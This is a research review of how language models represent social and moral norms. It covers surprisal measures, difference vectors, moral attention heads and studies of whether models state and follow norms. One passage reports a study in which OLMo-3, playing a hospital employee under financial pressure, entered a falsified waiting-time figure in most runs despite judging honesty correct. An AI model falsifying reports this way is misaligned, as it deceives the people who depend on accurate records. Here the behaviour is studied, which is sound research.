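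The choice of layer matters too. *LLMs Electrified* compared models' layers with brain recordings from a German reading experiment. Earlier layers corresponded more to how strongly words were associated, and deeper layers to how expected a word was. A difference that appears only in early layers may therefore come from word association.

Some violations may not show up in a model's hidden states. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured how unusual the hidden states were at each layer of three early language models. In the best of the three, grammatical errors produced unusual states in earlier layers than errors of meaning did, but violations of common sense produced none at any intermediate layer. Those models are old, but the result suggests that the absence of unusual states doesn't prove a model failed to detect a violation.

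Movement measures how far the state changes but not what the change represents, which is its main weakness for studying norms. The state might move just as far if Mira burst into song as if she broke a rule. Comparing the same word across the four tea club contexts removes some of this ambiguity, but finding out what the state represents requires decoding.

### What a decoder can find

A decoder is a simple program that learns to sort hidden states into categories. For *In Machina N400*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave 1,520 sentences, such as "The baker near the school bakes bread," to Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. In half of the sentences, the last word made no sense, such as "sunlight" instead of "bread". For each of the model's 32 layers, the researchers trained a decoder to tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

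The decoders did better than chance only in layers 18 to 30. At the best layer, 22, the decoder scored a randomly chosen nonsensical sentence as more nonsensical than a randomly chosen sensible one about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This result is modest, but the decoder had very little information because the researchers reduced each layer's activity to a single average.

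The experiment also shows how a decoder can succeed for the wrong reason. Nonsensical endings such as "sunlight" and "gravity" differ from "bread" in any sentence, so a decoder could partly rely on the kind of word instead of whether it fits. The violation also always came at the end of the sentence. Researchers can guard against such shortcuts by training a decoder on some sentences and testing it on others where the shortcuts would fail.

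### Difference vectors, step by step

Lepori and colleagues used the sentences that Hu, Sosa and Ullman had written about probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events.

To build a difference vector for two categories, such as probable and impossible, they ran both sentences of each matched pair through the model and recorded the hidden state at the final period. They subtracted one state from the other and averaged the result over all n pairs:

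v = (1/n) Σ [h(probable) − h(impossible)].

Differences between individual pairs, such as whether they are about drinks or cakes, should mostly average out and leave what the pairs have in common. To classify a new pair, the researchers calculated how far each sentence's state points in the direction of v (its dot product with v) and counted the sentence with the higher score as the probable one.

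The four categories make six pairings, and the layer that best separates two categories could differ from one pairing to another. For each pairing, the researchers therefore divided the sentences into five parts, built the vector from four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. They chose the layer with the best average result and then rebuilt the vector from all five parts.

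The researchers compared the vectors with sentence probabilities and with two kinds of control direction. One control used random directions, and the other used the directions in which the model's states vary most on ordinary text, to check whether any prominent direction would work as well.

The most important test used sentences from other experiments. The vectors for impossibility came from violations of physics, but some of the new sentences violated biology, such as one about someone born with two wings. Others swapped roles, as in a laptop buying a teacher. In some pairs, word association favored the wrong answer. For example, a traveler funding scientific research is odd and a microscope funding it is nonsensical, but "microscope" is more closely associated with science.

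In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the difference vectors matched or beat sentence probabilities on every pairing, sometimes by a wide margin. They also worked on the pairs designed to mislead, whereas sentence probabilities were systematically wrong on the microscope type. Results were mixed in smaller models, where sentence probabilities were better at separating probable from inconceivable events.

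The distinctions appeared in the same order from smaller to larger models, from earlier to later layers, and during the training of one 7-billion-parameter model. Models first separated inconceivable events from all others, then probable from impossible events, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Forbidden and optional acts are both possible and can be equally common, so the distinction between them may also appear late and be absent in small models.

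### Matching where people disagree

People sometimes disagree about what is possible, and Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors reflected this disagreement. They scored each sentence on three of the vectors and used the scores to predict how people's answers would split. When predicting the answers for a sentence, they left that sentence out of the data used to fit the prediction. The table gives some results for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

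| "Someone is about to..." | People who called it possible (%) | Predicted from the vectors (%) | Predicted from probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100 | 94 | 59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53 | 67 | 63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5 | 25 | 60 |
| clean a cloud | 5 | 9 | 57 |

Part of the advantage could come from having three scores per sentence instead of one. But predictions from three control directions were also worse, so the number of scores does not fully explain it.

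Scores on the probable–improbable vector closely followed people's ratings of how likely an event was. Scores on the impossible–inconceivable vector were related to how easily people could picture the sentence. The improbable–impossible vector was harder to interpret because its scores were related to several things, including likelihood and whether the sentence made sense. A vector can therefore sort sentences correctly while also measuring things its name doesn't suggest.

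In a preliminary intervention, Lepori and colleagues added the vectors to two models' hidden states while the models generated text. One model normally continued "Someone measured the furniture using a" with "tape measure", but when steered toward the impossible, it continued with a telescope or a microscope. The unmodified models assigned lower probability to text steered toward the impossible than to text steered toward the improbable, and the lowest probability to text steered toward the inconceivable.

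This is some evidence that the vectors affect what a model predicts. But some continuations were garbled, and the researchers did not compare the vectors with random ones of the same strength, so some of the added surprise may have come from disrupting the model.

### Adding "forbidden"

The four categories do not include "forbidden". Forbidden acts can be probable, like speeding, or improbable, like leaving a restaurant without paying, so the new vector should separate forbidden acts from optional ones that are equally likely.

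The tea club stories could provide the sentences. The researcher would record the hidden state at the period after Mira passes the bowl, before anyone reacts. Simply subtracting the "optional" state from the "required" state would not be enough, because the result could reflect the order of the words in the rule. A better vector also uses the stories in which she passes the bowl to the left:

v = average of [h(required, right) − h(required, left)] − [h(optional, right) − h(optional, left)].

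"Required" and "optional" describe the rule about passing left. The subtractions inside the brackets remove whatever the rule's wording adds regardless of what Mira does. Subtracting the second bracket from the first removes the ordinary difference between "right" and "left". The remainder should be the effect of breaking the rule. The researcher would then repeat this with the directions swapped and average over dozens of story families.

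The vector should also work on norms that the stories never mention. A driver slightly over the speed limit should score high, and a shopper in a top hat should score low. The probable–improbable vector should rate the top hat as less probable than the speeding. If both vectors rank the acts in the same order, the supposed norm vector may only measure rarity. Misfortunes, such as Mira burning her tongue, would test whether the norm vector measures unpleasantness.

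Where people disagree about a norm, the researcher could compare the scores with the share of volunteers who say someone broke it. Lepori and colleagues made this kind of comparison for judgments about what is possible.

### Is there a moral mechanism?

Since the first searches for morality inside language models, it has been hard to rule out unpleasantness as an explanation for the results. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for a "moral direction" in BERT, an early Google model. They turned verbs into questions such as "Should I lie?" and found the direction along which the model's representations of these questions varied most, which accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation. Scores along this direction correlated with people's judgments of what one should do, including for phrases with added context.

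But the verbs came from lists of positive, neutral and negative actions, and included "love", "help", "steal" and "lie". Loving someone is pleasant as well as approved, so the direction could reflect a general sense of good and bad. The scores did not always change with context either. Having a gun, for example, scored badly across several contexts.

Suppose a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "wrong". The parts of the model that produce this answer might respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct, or to the word "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate these possibilities.

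To tell these apart, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases, each with a better and a worse version. Five people who did not know the purpose of each pair rated 242 of them, and 227 passed:

- 80 moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child.
- 107 pairs about other standards: 37 about prudence, 22 about etiquette, 24 about taste and 24 about evidence. One of the etiquette pairs is about greeting or avoiding the host at a party.
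- 40 descriptive pairs, such as the harvest after steady rain or after a severe drought.

The researchers tested seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each phrase ended in either "is morally" or just "is". To encourage the model to continue with a judgment, the researchers put two sentences before the phrase that described one thing as good and another as bad. The score was the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving ones.

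They concentrated on attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. To measure a head's effect, they ran the worse phrase through the model but copied in that head's output from the better phrase. If mocking a child then seemed more acceptable, the head helped to produce the judgment. They divided each head's effect by the total for all heads:

shareₕ = |eₕ| / Σ |eₖ|,

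where eₕ is the effect of head h and the sum runs over all heads in the model.

The table covers the ten heads in each model that seemed most specifically moral, based on an earlier set of 73 moral pairs. It compares these heads' average share for different kinds of pairs. A ratio of 1 means the heads mattered equally for both kinds.

| Comparison | With "morally" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs against other standards | 1.00 | 0.90 |
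| Other standards against good or bad things | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Other standards against good or bad events in someone's life | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The supposedly moral heads had the same share for etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence as for morality. The last row, which is even more important for a test of norms, comes from 58 extra pairs in which nobody's conduct is judged, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads' share was the same for these events as for the other standards. One would expect this if the heads evaluate what is good or bad for people, whether or not a norm applies. This evidence is a little weaker because language models, not human raters, checked the 58 pairs.

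### Removing the heads

The models did use these heads. When Liga and colleagues replaced the ten heads' output with its average, the typical model's preference for the better version shrank by 23 per cent on moral pairs and 28 per cent on the other standards. Without the word "morally", the reductions were 18 and 21 per cent.

The heads also mattered for text that the researchers had not written, 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark that labels conduct as acceptable or unacceptable. Removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. But when models had to choose between two phrases labeled A and B, the heads mattered more than every random set in only about half of the models. Their role may therefore depend on the answer being an evaluative word. The tea club example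 would need its own test because "scolded" is not quite such a word.

The models also contained information about which standard applied. When a phrase ended in "is a matter of", the models' completions matched the human raters' choice of standard 81 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among the five standards. In seven of the eight smaller models, removing a direction associated with moral words weakened moral judgments by 2 to 11 per cent and had less effect on other kinds of judgment.

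Decoding the standard from heads' output did not show which heads mattered to the judgment. A decoder identified the standard from the ten heads' output in 83 per cent of cases, but those heads contributed a similar share of the judgment whatever the standard was. Another decoder did equally well on the output of ten random heads, which contributed far less to the judgment.

The study's main result on norms is that it found no mechanism for judging conduct separate from general evaluation. The models could still represent norms. Every pair changes the act itself, so none tests the effect of changing only whether a rule forbids it. A model could represent the rule elsewhere and pass the result to a general evaluation mechanism. Some of the standards are also not norms in the sense of a group's requirements. For example, forgetting to inspect a tent is unwise, but people usually don't punish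 it.

### How a component can look more moral than it is

Liga and colleagues' study shows how easily a weaker design could have seemed to find a moral mechanism. In one small Llama model, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the original moral pairs than on the descriptive ones. This was because copying a head's output generally had a larger effect on moral prompts, about 2.25 times as large on average, not because most of the model was devoted to morality. Using shares instead of raw effects removes this difference.

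Much of the apparent specialization came from the frame, the fixed text around each phrase. The original moral prompts ended in "is morally", while the descriptive ones ended in phrases such as "is typically". When moral and other normative pairs had the same frame and answer words, the average effect was only 1.03 times as large for the moral pairs as for the others.

The frame also skewed the search for moral features. A feature is one of many patterns that a separate program, a sparse autoencoder, learns to combine to approximate a hidden state. In one test, a set of 91 apparently moral features had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts. The average fell to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally" at the end of the prompts. On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the prompts ended in "morally".

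The new pairs confirmed that most of the features were detecting the word "morally". With that word at the end, a phrase about a harvest activated the features 70 to 99 per cent as strongly as a moral phrase did. The feature programs also captured little of what changed between the better and worse versions, so they may have missed real moral features. Similarly, in the tea club contexts, a feature that responds to "required" is not a feature for broken rules, which is another reason to include the word in every context.

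Testing components on the same items used to find them can also mislead researchers, because some heads will score well on those items by luck. Liga and colleagues therefore picked ten heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. As a further check, they picked heads using half of the pairs about other standards. With "morally" in the prompt, heads picked for morality had a share 1.04 times as large on new moral pairs as on pairs about other standards. For heads picked for the other standards, the share was 1.01 times as large on pairs about those standards as on moral pairs. With both ratios so close to 1, there is almost no specifically moral effect to explain.

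### A structured moral map?

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They use a psychological theory that divides morality into five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they collected about 200 scenarios and built a difference vector from each of 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used breaches of social convention as a control.

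The researchers then scored Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern. In all seven base models, each of the five vectors separated posts about its own concern from the control. They conclude that training on text alone produces a structured representation of morality, which later training only modifies.

The separation was sometimes slight, however. Yu and colleagues report scores above 0.55 in every case, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. They also report each result at the layer where the separation was largest, which can exaggerate a weak effect, just as testing heads on the items used to find them can.

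When the researchers added one of the vectors to a model's hidden states, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire shifted toward the corresponding concern. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effect. The shift was nearly proportional to how strongly the vector was applied in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. This is good evidence that the vectors affect what models say about morality.

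Liga and colleagues point out that the two studies are compatible, because a model can have separate directions for what a situation is about and a shared mechanism for deciding whether it is bad. In one of their interventions, pushing models from the other standards toward morality made them more likely to label a matter as moral but lowered their evaluation of every kind of phrase. Pushing along a general direction from unacceptable to acceptable raised the evaluation of moral, other normative and descriptive phrases in all 14 models.

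The vectors of Yu and colleagues have another limitation for testing norms. They distinguish one kind of wrong from another, such as cruelty from disloyalty. A model could do that from the topic alone, without representing whether a particular act is allowed. Comparing moral wrongs with breaches of convention does not solve this, since both break a norm. A test of norms should compare the same act when it is forbidden and when it is optional.

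### Changing whether the model expects a scolding

The tea club's "forbidden" vector would allow that comparison. The researcher would build it from some of the story families, then remove it from the hidden states at the sentence about Mira's act in the others. If the model uses this information, removing it should weaken the rule's effect on the relative probability of "scolded" and "thanked". In the invented example, the obligation effect of 3.5 bits should shrink, while the frequency effect of 1.0 bits should stay about the same. Adding the vector in stories where passing left is optional should make "scolded" more probable.

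Removing random directions would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all. A stricter control is to remove a general good–bad direction, built from misfortunes and lucky events such as the raffle. If that shrinks the obligation effect as much as removing the "forbidden" vector does, general evaluation may be enough to explain the effect. If only removing the "forbidden" vector shrinks it that much, and the model still predicts sympathy when Mira burns her tongue, the case that the model represents a norm is much stronger.

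Copying the model's entire final state at "The others" from one story into another would change the prediction regardless of why the two stories' predictions differed, because that state directly determines the next word. Intervening earlier, at the sentence about the act, tests whether the model uses information about the broken rule to predict the reaction.

A failed intervention would be harder to interpret. In Liga and colleagues' study, most of the preference remained after the ten heads were removed, so other parts of the models must also have contributed to it. Similarly, a model could store a rule in several places, or recompute it from the original words when predicting the reaction. It could then still predict a scolding after the researcher has removed one direction.

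## Comparing surprise with what models say and do

A model that predicts that the tea club will scold Mira might still say, when asked, that she did nothing wrong. It might also pass the bowl the wrong way when it plays a member of the club. Researchers therefore need to compare what a model predicts with what it says and does.

Children's actions can differ from what they say and predict, too. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) studied children aged three to eight. The children said that they and others should share equally, and predicted that others had shared equally with them, but they did not share equally themselves until they were seven or eight. In a second experiment, children aged three to six correctly predicted that they would favor themselves, so they were not simply failing to carry out a good intention. Judged only by how they shared, the younger children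 would have seemed not to know a norm of equal sharing.

### Patterns of agreement and disagreement

The table lists the main combinations for a model. "Predicts" means a sanction is less surprising to the model after a violation than after a matched act that breaks no rule.

| Predicts | States the norm | Follows it | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model represents the norm and uses it, provided the controls have excluded surface cues |
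| Yes | Yes | No | The model represents the norm, but another goal wins or it fails to notice that the norm applies to its own situation |
| Yes | No | Either | The question is harder for the model than the prediction |
| No | Yes | Either | The model can repeat the rule but does not use it to form expectations, or it expects nobody to enforce the rule |
| No | No | Yes | The model has a habit, or copies what others do |
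| No | No | No | The model does not represent the norm, or it did not follow the story |

A question can be too hard because of task demands, psychologists' term for difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. Infants of six to nine months, for example, look at objects that someone names long before they can name those objects themselves. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found a similar effect in models. On word prediction and grammar, models did worse when they had to answer a question than when the researchers measured their probabilities directly, and the difference was largest in models that were small or had little training. A small model's failure to state a norm is therefore weak evidence that it does not represent that norm.

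Prompting a model is sometimes more sensitive than measuring probabilities, however. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) found that measuring probabilities nearly always gave the best results, but *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* reports exceptions among newer models. The second paper tested 17 models on which word a sentence should emphasize. For example, after "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is better than "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". All the models beat chance when the two sentences' probabilities were compared, but some of the larger ones did much better when asked to choose between the sentences.

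The suggested reason is that models rarely emphasize words unprompted, which makes both sentences improbable and the comparison noisy. Accuracy fell more when measured by probabilities than by choices after random symbols replaced the capitals. Stories about invented customs are also unusual text, so surprisal may underestimate what a large model understands about them.

### How well models state norms

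*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compares models' stated judgments with people's in detail. The researchers combined 37 behaviors, such as laughing, reading and fighting, with 15 settings, such as a church, a bus and a job interview, to make 555 situations. The study also happened to have 555 participants, all American, who each rated 50 situations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked four models to estimate the average rating of each situation.

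GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89 per cent of the variation in the averages and missed them by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than any participant's own ratings had. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed by 0.76 to 0.87 points, smaller errors than those of at least 98 per cent of the participants.

This does not mean that the models understand manners better than people do. The models had to predict an average, whereas people gave their own opinions, and someone who knows the average may still disagree with it. The researchers also averaged five answers from each model.

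Some of GPT-4.5's 89 per cent must come from knowing that fighting is worse than laughing almost everywhere, and that fewer behaviors are acceptable in a church than in a park, so the figure doesn't measure how well the model judges a behavior in its setting. A fairer test of norms would subtract the average for each behavior and each setting, then check how well the model predicts what remains.

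The errors are informative because many involve particular combinations. A negative number in the table means the model rated the behavior as less appropriate than people did.

| Situation | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
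| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took "reading in church" to mean reading hymns or scripture. Mumbling is the least disruptive way to talk during a film, but the word "mumbling" has a negative tone. If the models rated it lower for that reason, they relied on emotional tone, one of the low-level cues that a test of norms has to control.

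Across all 555 situations, different models' errors correlated at 0.29 to 0.60. Random error in the human averages would create some correlation, but probably not this much. Agreement among several models is therefore not independent evidence that they are right.

A single judgment can also combine two questions. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which models label an action as acceptable, unacceptable or neither in a given culture. To answer, a model must decide whether a norm applies and whether the action conforms to it. When the prompt named only a country and gave no rule, models performed close to chance at deciding whether a norm applied, but well above chance at deciding whether the action conformed. The overall score hid this difference. For the tea club, it would be better to ask separately whether the rule applies to Mira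 and whether she passed the bowl in the required direction.

Results also depend on the form of the answer. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested models on how people behave in different countries. The models scored 22 to 26 percentage points higher on English-speaking countries than on others when they wrote freely, but at most 11 points higher when they chose from a list. They often recognized customs that they had not mentioned when writing freely.

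### Infant experiments turned into questions

In *Comparing Machines and Children*, Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) rewrote twelve developmental experiments as text for LaMDA, an early Google model. Where the original experiment had measured looking, they asked LaMDA which event or character it preferred. They ran each task ten times and scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 5 meant that LaMDA did as well as a child.

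LaMDA averaged 4.33 on social and moral understanding, 2.91 on perception, 2.86 on understanding other minds and 1.34 on causal reasoning. It scored a perfect 5 for preferring a character who helps over one who hinders. It scored lower when someone dropped an object, because it sometimes offered to pick the object up even if the person had dropped it on purpose.

The perfect score is hard to interpret. When ManyBabies 4 repeated an experiment of this kind with hundreds of infants, only about half chose the helper, so LaMDA's answers matched the published finding but may not match how infants actually behave. LaMDA's training data also included descriptions of such experiments, and in early trials it cited the papers in its answers. Kosoy and colleagues therefore changed the names, objects and colors, and replaced made-up words that had since become well known.

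Turning a looking-time task into a question for a language model changes the task as well as the measure. An infant has to infer from puppets' movements that one is helping another, but a model can read this directly if the text contains the word "helps". The question also draws attention to the feature that matters. And a stated preference, like the preferences measured in ManyBabies 4, doesn't show what the model expects.

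*BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) uses a measure closer to surprise. It turns 19 developmental tasks into multiple-choice questions and takes the answer with the highest log-probability as the model's choice. Dhole tested two small models trained on the kind of text children encounter, one on ten times as much as the other. They averaged 52 and 54 per cent.

One task came from a violation-of-expectation experiment about false beliefs. The models got 9 and 10 of its 11 questions right, but only 7 each on the Sally-Anne task, a false-belief test that asks children where someone will look for an object. This difference doesn't show that expectations are easier for the models than explicit judgments, because both tasks had been converted to written questions and a gap of two or three questions could be chance. None of the 19 tasks concerned norms.

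### Who reacts, and how strongly

People also have expectations about what happens after a violation. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models share them. The study applies coauthor Cristina Bicchieri's distinction by asking both what observers would do and what they should do. Its dataset, NormReact, contains 450 violations based on situations from Reddit, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear. The researchers collected answers from 871 Americans and six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus.

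People's answers depended heavily on how well the observer knew the offender.

| Observer | Does nothing (%) | Confronts the offender (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Family member or close friend | 22 | 35 |
| Coworker, acquaintance or distant friend | 38 | 12.5 |
| Stranger | 60 | 8 |

The models predicted more gossip and more verbal confrontation than people did. The open-weight models made the largest error, greatly overestimating gossip among coworkers and acquaintances. The closed models and one open-weight model did shift towards inaction for strangers. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models shifted from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

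Rai and colleagues suspect that training text contains too much outrage, or that later training rewards clear condemnation. Reporting bias would have the same effect, because people rarely post stories about a stranger who saw something rude and walked on. These causes cannot be separated in this study because all six models were instruction-tuned. Running the scenarios on base models would help distinguish them.

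The human ratings are also an imperfect guide to real behavior. The researchers point out that people tend to overestimate how readily others punish, so the models may be even further from real behavior than from these ratings.

In the tea club stories, then, a larger obligation effect is not always better. A model that gives a scolding high probability after every breach would show a larger effect than one whose predictions reflect how often people let breaches pass. The reaction words should therefore include a neutral option, such as "ignored". The stories could also vary who reacts. If the model has learned who is entitled to object, its surprise should be lower when the scolding comes from Mira's sister than when it comes from a visitor.

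### Knowing a norm and not following it

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow unstated norms. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each saw 550 simulated scenes and, in each, planned a series of actions to reach an ordinary goal, such as crossing a road. They could reach the goal either by following the relevant norm, which for the road was to use the crosswalk, or by breaking it.

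Without any hint, the models reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. A reminder of the general topic, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9 per cent, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8 per cent. The models never washed a dish they had used when the prompt didn't mention washing up, but did so 43 per cent of the time when it stated the rule.

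Further tests on Gemini 3 Pro suggest that it often failed to notice that a norm applied. Giving it five general norms from a database raised compliance only from 21.6 to 24.5 per cent, while describing the relevant objects and people, without mentioning a norm, raised it to 67.1 per cent. But as the hints became more explicit, more of the failures came from sacrificing the norm for the goal or the goal for the norm.

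A model can also judge an act wrong and then choose it. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested models on 248 scenarios, written by Claude and GPT models, in which someone has a reason to break a norm. In one, a hospital will lose a bonus that pays for three jobs unless its average waiting time is under 30 minutes, and the true average is 38. OLMo-3, a small open model, judged that the employee entering the figure should enter the true one, but when it played the employee, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

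Each scenario has a twin without the pressure, in which the bonus and the jobs disappear. The twins are necessary because OLMo-3 reasoned before judging but had to act at once, and this alone could produce a gap. The main analysis covers scenarios in which OLMo-3 made the wrong choice at least some of the time. On average, it gave the wrong option a probability of 0.44 when acting and 0.26 when judging. In the twins, the figures were 0.28 and 0.16. The effect of pressure is the difference between the two gaps:

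(0.44 − 0.26) − (0.28 − 0.16) = 0.06,

or 0.054 before rounding, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.021 to 0.086. The effect is small but fairly clear. A cruder count of how often OLMo-3 mostly acted against its judgment gave 19 per cent with pressure and 10 per cent without it, but that difference was at the edge of what chance could produce.

Comparing models is more useful for interpreting failures. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 had a similar gap, but Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built from the same base model, had no detectable gap. Both models started with what the base model had learned from predicting text, so a model's failure to act on a norm may come from its later training rather than from a missing representation.

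### Learning a norm from silence

All these norms, or very similar ones, appear in training text. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested norms that no model could have learned in advance. They placed a small Gemma model as a newcomer in a group with two other AI agents discussing difficult exam questions. The group enforced one of 48 arbitrary norms, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message or writing "plok" in place of "therefore". If the newcomer's message followed the norm, the others shared their reasoning. Otherwise, they replied "No response."

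Nobody told the newcomer about the norm. At first it mostly watched the others, but over 50 questions it took part more and more. It had an incentive to learn because the others' reasoning helped it answer correctly.

In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of the last ten discussions. It rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a version of the much stronger Claude Sonnet. The researchers may have made this harder by instructing it to find "constructive ways to re-establish dialogue" if the others would not engage. That wording suggests being friendlier or more persuasive rather than looking for a hidden rule.

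The researchers then added a module, a separate step in which a language model rewrites the newcomer's draft. They tried four kinds:

- Direct Edit changes the draft to match the patterns in earlier discussions, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then applies the description.
- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what each agent seems to believe the norm is.
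- Contrastive compares the group's own messages with the newcomer messages that they refused to answer.

All four helped, but the results varied widely. Direct Edit did best, following the norm about 61 per cent of the time, although it did not require inferring the norm. Infer + Edit followed the norm 63 per cent of the time with a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model and 6 per cent with a smaller Qwen model.

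Compliance also varied with the type of norm. The modules followed norms about inserting a symbol or fixed phrase 61 per cent of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17 per cent of the time. They followed the norm of using the word "true" exactly twice 6 per cent of the time. A model could know that norm and still miscount, so low compliance does not show that it failed to detect the norm.

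### Copying what nobody enforces

In a harder version, individual group members also had habits that nobody enforced, such as adding a star to every message. The newcomer often copied these habits along with the norm, and the models that followed the norm best also copied the habits most.

Some of this copying is unsurprising. The Direct Edit prompt instructs the model to make the draft consistent with the communication patterns in the transcripts, which include members' habits. Infer + Edit received only messages that followed the norm, so it could not compare them with messages that the group had refused to answer.

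The results for the other two modules are stronger evidence, because both modules had information about refusals. These modules copied less, but still often. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly included the lightning bolt in its description of the norm, but added a star and the words "side" and "velmish". In another, the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module gave the norm as including "velmish".

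Copying everything might still be a sensible strategy if copying takes little effort and exclusion has serious consequences. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited messages to 200 words, told the models about the limit, and gave group members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. A newcomer that could tell habits from norms should have dropped the sonnet and kept the emoji. But compliance and correct answers both fell steeply in nearly all conditions, and by more than half with the large Gemma model, which had done best before.

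Children also copy unnecessary actions, such as tapping a box before opening it. Psychologists call this over-imitation. One explanation is that children take the unnecessary action to be a norm. If so, the copying suggests that they are looking for rules. But preschoolers copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback. So even if people follow norms by completing patterns, as Leibo and colleagues propose, children evidently do not complete every pattern they see.

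The comparison is not exact, because the children's experiments did not involve a group that enforced one rule and ignored other habits. Still, some models named the wrong rule in their written descriptions, which suggests that their mistakes were not only in carrying out the norm. But a written description is a stated judgment, and a model might list the star as required yet correctly predict that the others will answer a message that lacks one.

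### Adding a measure of surprise

Surprisal could test that prediction directly. A researcher would give an open-weight model a transcript of earlier discussions and one new message from the newcomer, then measure the surprisal of "No response." as the reply. Because the group always refuses with these same words, the researcher wouldn't need to add up the probabilities of many differently worded rebukes.

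Suppose the norm is to include a lightning bolt, and one member has a habit of adding a star. The transcript must contain enough evidence to distinguish the norm from the habit, so some refused messages should have a star and some answered ones should not. The new message comes in four versions that differ only in these symbols. The scores below are invented.

| The newcomer's message contains | Surprisal of "No response." (bits) |
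|---|---|
| Bolt and star | 6.0 |
| Bolt only | 5.5 |
| Star only | 2.0 |
| Neither | 1.5 |

The norm effect is the average with the bolt minus the average without it:

(6.0 + 5.5)/2 − (2.0 + 1.5)/2 = 4.0 bits.

The habit effect is the same calculation for the star:

(6.0 + 2.0)/2 − (5.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.5 bits.

This model assigns a refusal one-sixteenth the probability when the message contains the bolt, while the star makes little difference. Its predictions therefore reflect which behavior the group enforces, regardless of what it writes in its own messages.

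The experiment needs two controls. In half of the groups, the star should be the norm and the bolt the habit, in case models associate one symbol with approval. The researcher should also shuffle the replies in some transcripts, which keeps the messages and the number of refusals the same but removes any consistent rule. The norm effect should disappear in the shuffled transcripts.

Next, the same model reads the same transcript and writes its own message. The researcher checks the message for the bolt, then states the rule and lets the model try again, as in NormAct. Comparing the results helps locate the failure.

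| Norm effect | Follows the norm unprompted | Follows it when told the rule | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | The model did not detect the norm |
| Clear | No | Yes | It detected the norm but did not act on it |
| Clear | No | No | It detected the norm but cannot or will not carry it out |
| No larger than the habit effect | Yes | Yes | It copies without distinguishing norms from habits |

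If there is no norm effect, the researcher should check whether one appears when the transcript states the rule. If it still doesn't, the measure may not work for that model. If the model detected the norm but did not act on it, the researcher can tell it to do whatever will get an answer, without mentioning a rule. If it then includes the bolt, it probably lacked a reason to comply or had not connected the norm with its own message.

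The same method could explain the result with the sonnets. If the model expects the group to refuse a message without a sonnet, it has mistaken a habit for a norm. If it expects the group to answer and writes the sonnet anyway, it has distinguished the habit from a norm but not used that distinction.
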